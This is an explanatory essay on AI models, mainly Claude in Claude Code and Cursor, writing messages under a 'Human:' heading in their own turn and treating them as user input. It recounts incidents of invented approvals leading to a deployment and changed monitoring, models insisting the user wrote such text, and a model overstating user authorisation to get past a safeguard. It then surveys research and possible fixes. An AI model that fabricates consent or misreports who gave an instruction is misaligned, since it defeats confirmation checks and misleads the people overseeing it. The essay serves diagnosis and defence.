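Claude Code, a program from Anthropic, lets Claude edit files and run commands on a user's computer. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes a session in which Dwyer, a programmer, asked Claude to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed five typos, wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that Dwyer had written the message. In another session, Claude asked whether it should search again for some missing flights, then thanked itself and wrote that "I" would check the rest by hand.

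In spring 2026, two users saw something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while Claude Code was monitoring training runs unattended. Between checks, it produced messages headed "Human:". Some of them told it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. In another user's session with Opus 4.6, Claude asked whether to commit its work (record it in the project's history). A notice arrived that a background task had finished, and the text after it said yes and added an instruction about a default setting. Claude had started to act on it when the user interrupted. When told that the user hadn't typed the message, Claude agreed and reported that it hadn't changed anything.

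In April, Dwyer (2026) gathered more cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to tear down a server with an H100, an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user.

Nobody seems to have published a rate, but long unattended sessions would reveal even a rare fault. If, hypothetically, Claude ran past its turn once in 10,000 replies, someone who gets twenty replies a day would wait well over a year, on average, to see it. An agent that makes 500 checks overnight would have about a 5% chance of doing it each night.

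The behaviour also appeared outside Claude Code. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (RYSH233, 2026), from May, describes a case in the code editor Cursor, running Opus 4.7. The agent had offered options A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared under a "Human:" heading, with a date and the tags that Cursor puts around real messages, and the agent carried on as if RYSH233 had sent it. Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor was sending the model false notices that finished replies had been interrupted, and that the model was repeating Cursor's tags in its output. They later said that the false notices had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the fake user messages.

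Anthropic has come closest to explaining this in Claude Code's release notes. Notices about background tasks now "explicitly state that no human input has occurred", so that Claude doesn't act on approvals fabricated in the transcript. Anthropic doesn't give a cause there, but the change fits the Opus 4.6 case well, in which Claude had asked a question and a notice arrived where the user's answer would normally have been.

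### Unfinished prompts and later models

In July 2026 users found that they could provoke something similar in Claude Opus 5 by sending a message that seemed to break off, such as "see the below" followed by a dash. *claude opus 5 dangling document effect* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports that the model sometimes replied to just three dashes with an entire document. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post, interprets this as the model acting like a base model and completing the user's prompt. When asked why it had written the text, Claude consistently claimed that the user had sent it.

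Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, collected several hundred such replies, including a request for a darker version of a story about a duck and a dialogue with turns labelled "Human" and "Assistant". The supposed users wrote in Claude's favourite phrases and mentioned details from Nicholls's own saved memory, so Nicholls thinks it very unlikely that Claude was leaking other people's prompts, as some readers of similar replies suspected. The trick also worked on Opus 4.8. From 2 August, it no longer worked reliably for Nicholls on Opus 5.

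Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs", a broad category that may include user messages. The company also found, through internal monitoring, rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around a safeguard by overstating what the user had authorised, which differs from inventing a user message but can have the same practical result.

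### Competing explanations

Dwyer at first blamed Claude Code, the software around the model, which might have been labelling Claude's internal text as the user's. Readers then reported similar behaviour with other programs and models, including on ChatGPT's website, often in conversations close to the maximum length the model could read. A fault in Claude Code alone wouldn't explain these reports.

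The model may instead be writing or misreading the turn markers itself. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows Anthropic's standard dialogue format, which labels the turns "Human" and "Assistant", and notes that the same labels can occur as ordinary text in a program. If Claude writes "Human:" during its own turn, the text that follows will look to it much like a message from the user. This would explain the heading on the invented messages and why Claude later insists that the user wrote them, since the transcript is its only record of who said what.

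Training on users' words could contribute, because setting mₜ to 1 throughout a conversation would train the model to write the user's turns as well as its own. But base models can already write users' turns, so this training isn't needed to explain the ability, and it doesn't explain why the assistant's turn failed to end.

A more worrying idea is that the model invents the approval it lacks. If training rewards a model both for finishing tasks and for obeying the user, inventing the user's approval would satisfy both. Many of the reported messages are approvals, but real users mostly approve too. If they say yes to nine commits in ten, a model that only predicts their answers will also invent a yes nine times in ten. Dwyer also points out that people are more likely to notice an invented message when it permits something bad.

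A record of the exact tokens exchanged between the program and the model would show whether the software or the model produced the "Human:" message, and whether the message contained a special token or only plain text. To test the effect of training, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, score the users' words for only one of them, and count how often each runs past its turn. To test whether models invent permission when it is convenient, they could replay sessions that stop at a question, changing only whether the next action requires approval. If the model invented approvals more often when it needed one, that would strongly support the worrying explanation.

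The consequences are worse when the model is an agent. Gemini's user could read the extra prompt, find it entertaining and ignore it, but Claude Code published an article before Dwyer could object. The usual protection against such mistakes is to ask the user for confirmation, which doesn't work if the model also writes the user's answer.

A program can avoid this by accepting approval only from input it has recorded as typed at the keyboard. Anthropic fixed a related fault in Claude Code, which had counted messages from scheduled tasks as keyboard input and let them approve pending actions. That fix works even if the model misidentifies who sent a message. The new wording in background notices is weaker protection because it depends on how the model responds to it.

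### Making a model write as the user

Researchers can also put a chat model in the user's place deliberately. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, did this with 11 open-weight models: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two of gpt-oss, and GLM-4.7. After each model answered a question from a standard test, the researchers' software opened a user turn and had the same model write it.

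Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. The judge agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of the examples they checked. These scores measure the quality of a user's turn that the software forced the model to write, not how often a model starts one unprompted, so they can't give a rate for the Claude Code or Gemini cases.

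Genuine follow-ups were rare when the temperature was set to 0, so that the software always took the most likely token. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Qwen3.5 models' accuracy rose with size from 41.6% to 96.8%, but none produced genuine follow-ups more than 1% of the time. Some models produced them more often on other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rate of genuine follow-ups was 13.1% for Qwen3.5-9B and 17% to 21% for the gpt-oss models.

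The most common failure differed by family:

| Text written as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's prompt | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Repeats or continues the assistant's answer | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Plans an answer, as an assistant would | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Is empty or too short to mean anything | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Is a plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

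Qwen3.5-27B answered essentially every GSM8K problem and then, writing as the user, copied the question exactly. For example, it did this after correctly answering how many arm-wrestling opponents John had lost to.

At temperature 1, where the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities, Qwen3.5-27B's rate on GSM8K rose from 0% to 22%. Such a jump can happen when the most likely opening is a copy of the prompt. If copying had a 70% chance, for example, always choosing the most likely opening would produce a copy every time, while random draws would avoid it 30% of the time. On the same problems, gpt-oss-120b reached only 0.1%.

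The content of the assistant's answer also mattered. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answers to GSM8K problems, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 1% to 55%, and its replies included requests to complete the answer. Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at zero.

One of their training experiments suggests that a model can get much better at writing the user's turn without any scored practice at it, so Claude may not have needed such practice either. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of longer conversations, scoring only the assistant's turns. Its rate of genuine follow-ups on GPQA Diamond still rose from 2% to 46%, although its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3%.

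Chat models tend to play the user badly, even when explicitly instructed to do so. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that better assistants were worse at imitating users. Real users write with little effort, leave things out and clarify them later, whereas developers train assistants to be thorough and well organised. The researchers therefore trained separate models to write as users. GPT-4o's score on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when these more realistic simulated users presented the problems.

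This may be why the flight message struck Dwyer as oddly detailed. Most people would have typed "that's enough", but this message thanked Claude, celebrated solving a captcha, quoted a price and explained what the user would do next.

### The persona selection model

In Anthropic's persona selection model, Marks and colleagues hold that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is close to janus's position in "Simulators", and it implies that a chat model can still write other characters when the text calls for them.

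Their evidence includes text written outside the Assistant's turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using a chat template, it continued the request as part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This sometimes happens inside the template too. When the user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a computer program, apparently because the brackets made the conversation look like code.

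Another of their experiments fits the theory less easily. In a user's message, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would toss a coin and give it an easy probability problem for heads, or ask it to help poison a city's water supply for tails. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with each, the model consistently favoured the task it preferred as the Assistant, while its base model stayed near 50%.

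On the opposing view, later training changes more than which character the model plays. In the strongest version of this view, the model has acquired goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that training adds new things, including small models that seem to have learned to solve chess puzzles from scratch. They think that expanding later training may weaken one argument for the persona selection model, which is that this training mostly draws out what the base model could already do. But they are unsure whether the persona selection model itself will become less accurate, and they didn't notice its predictions of behaviour getting worse in 2025, when developers expanded this training substantially. For the coin tosses, they suggest a milder explanation, that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. The experiment doesn't decide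 between these views, but it does rule out the idea that Sonnet 4.5 neutrally predicts what users write.

That makes the permission explanation for Claude Code's invented approvals more plausible, and this explanation doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. If the Assistant's preferences influence what the model writes for the user, an invented user will tend to want what the Assistant wants. The coin toss involved one model and an artificial question, so the result may not apply to commits and deployments. Anthropic could check by ending a session at "Shall I commit this?" and comparing how often Claude and its base model write a yes in the user's turn.
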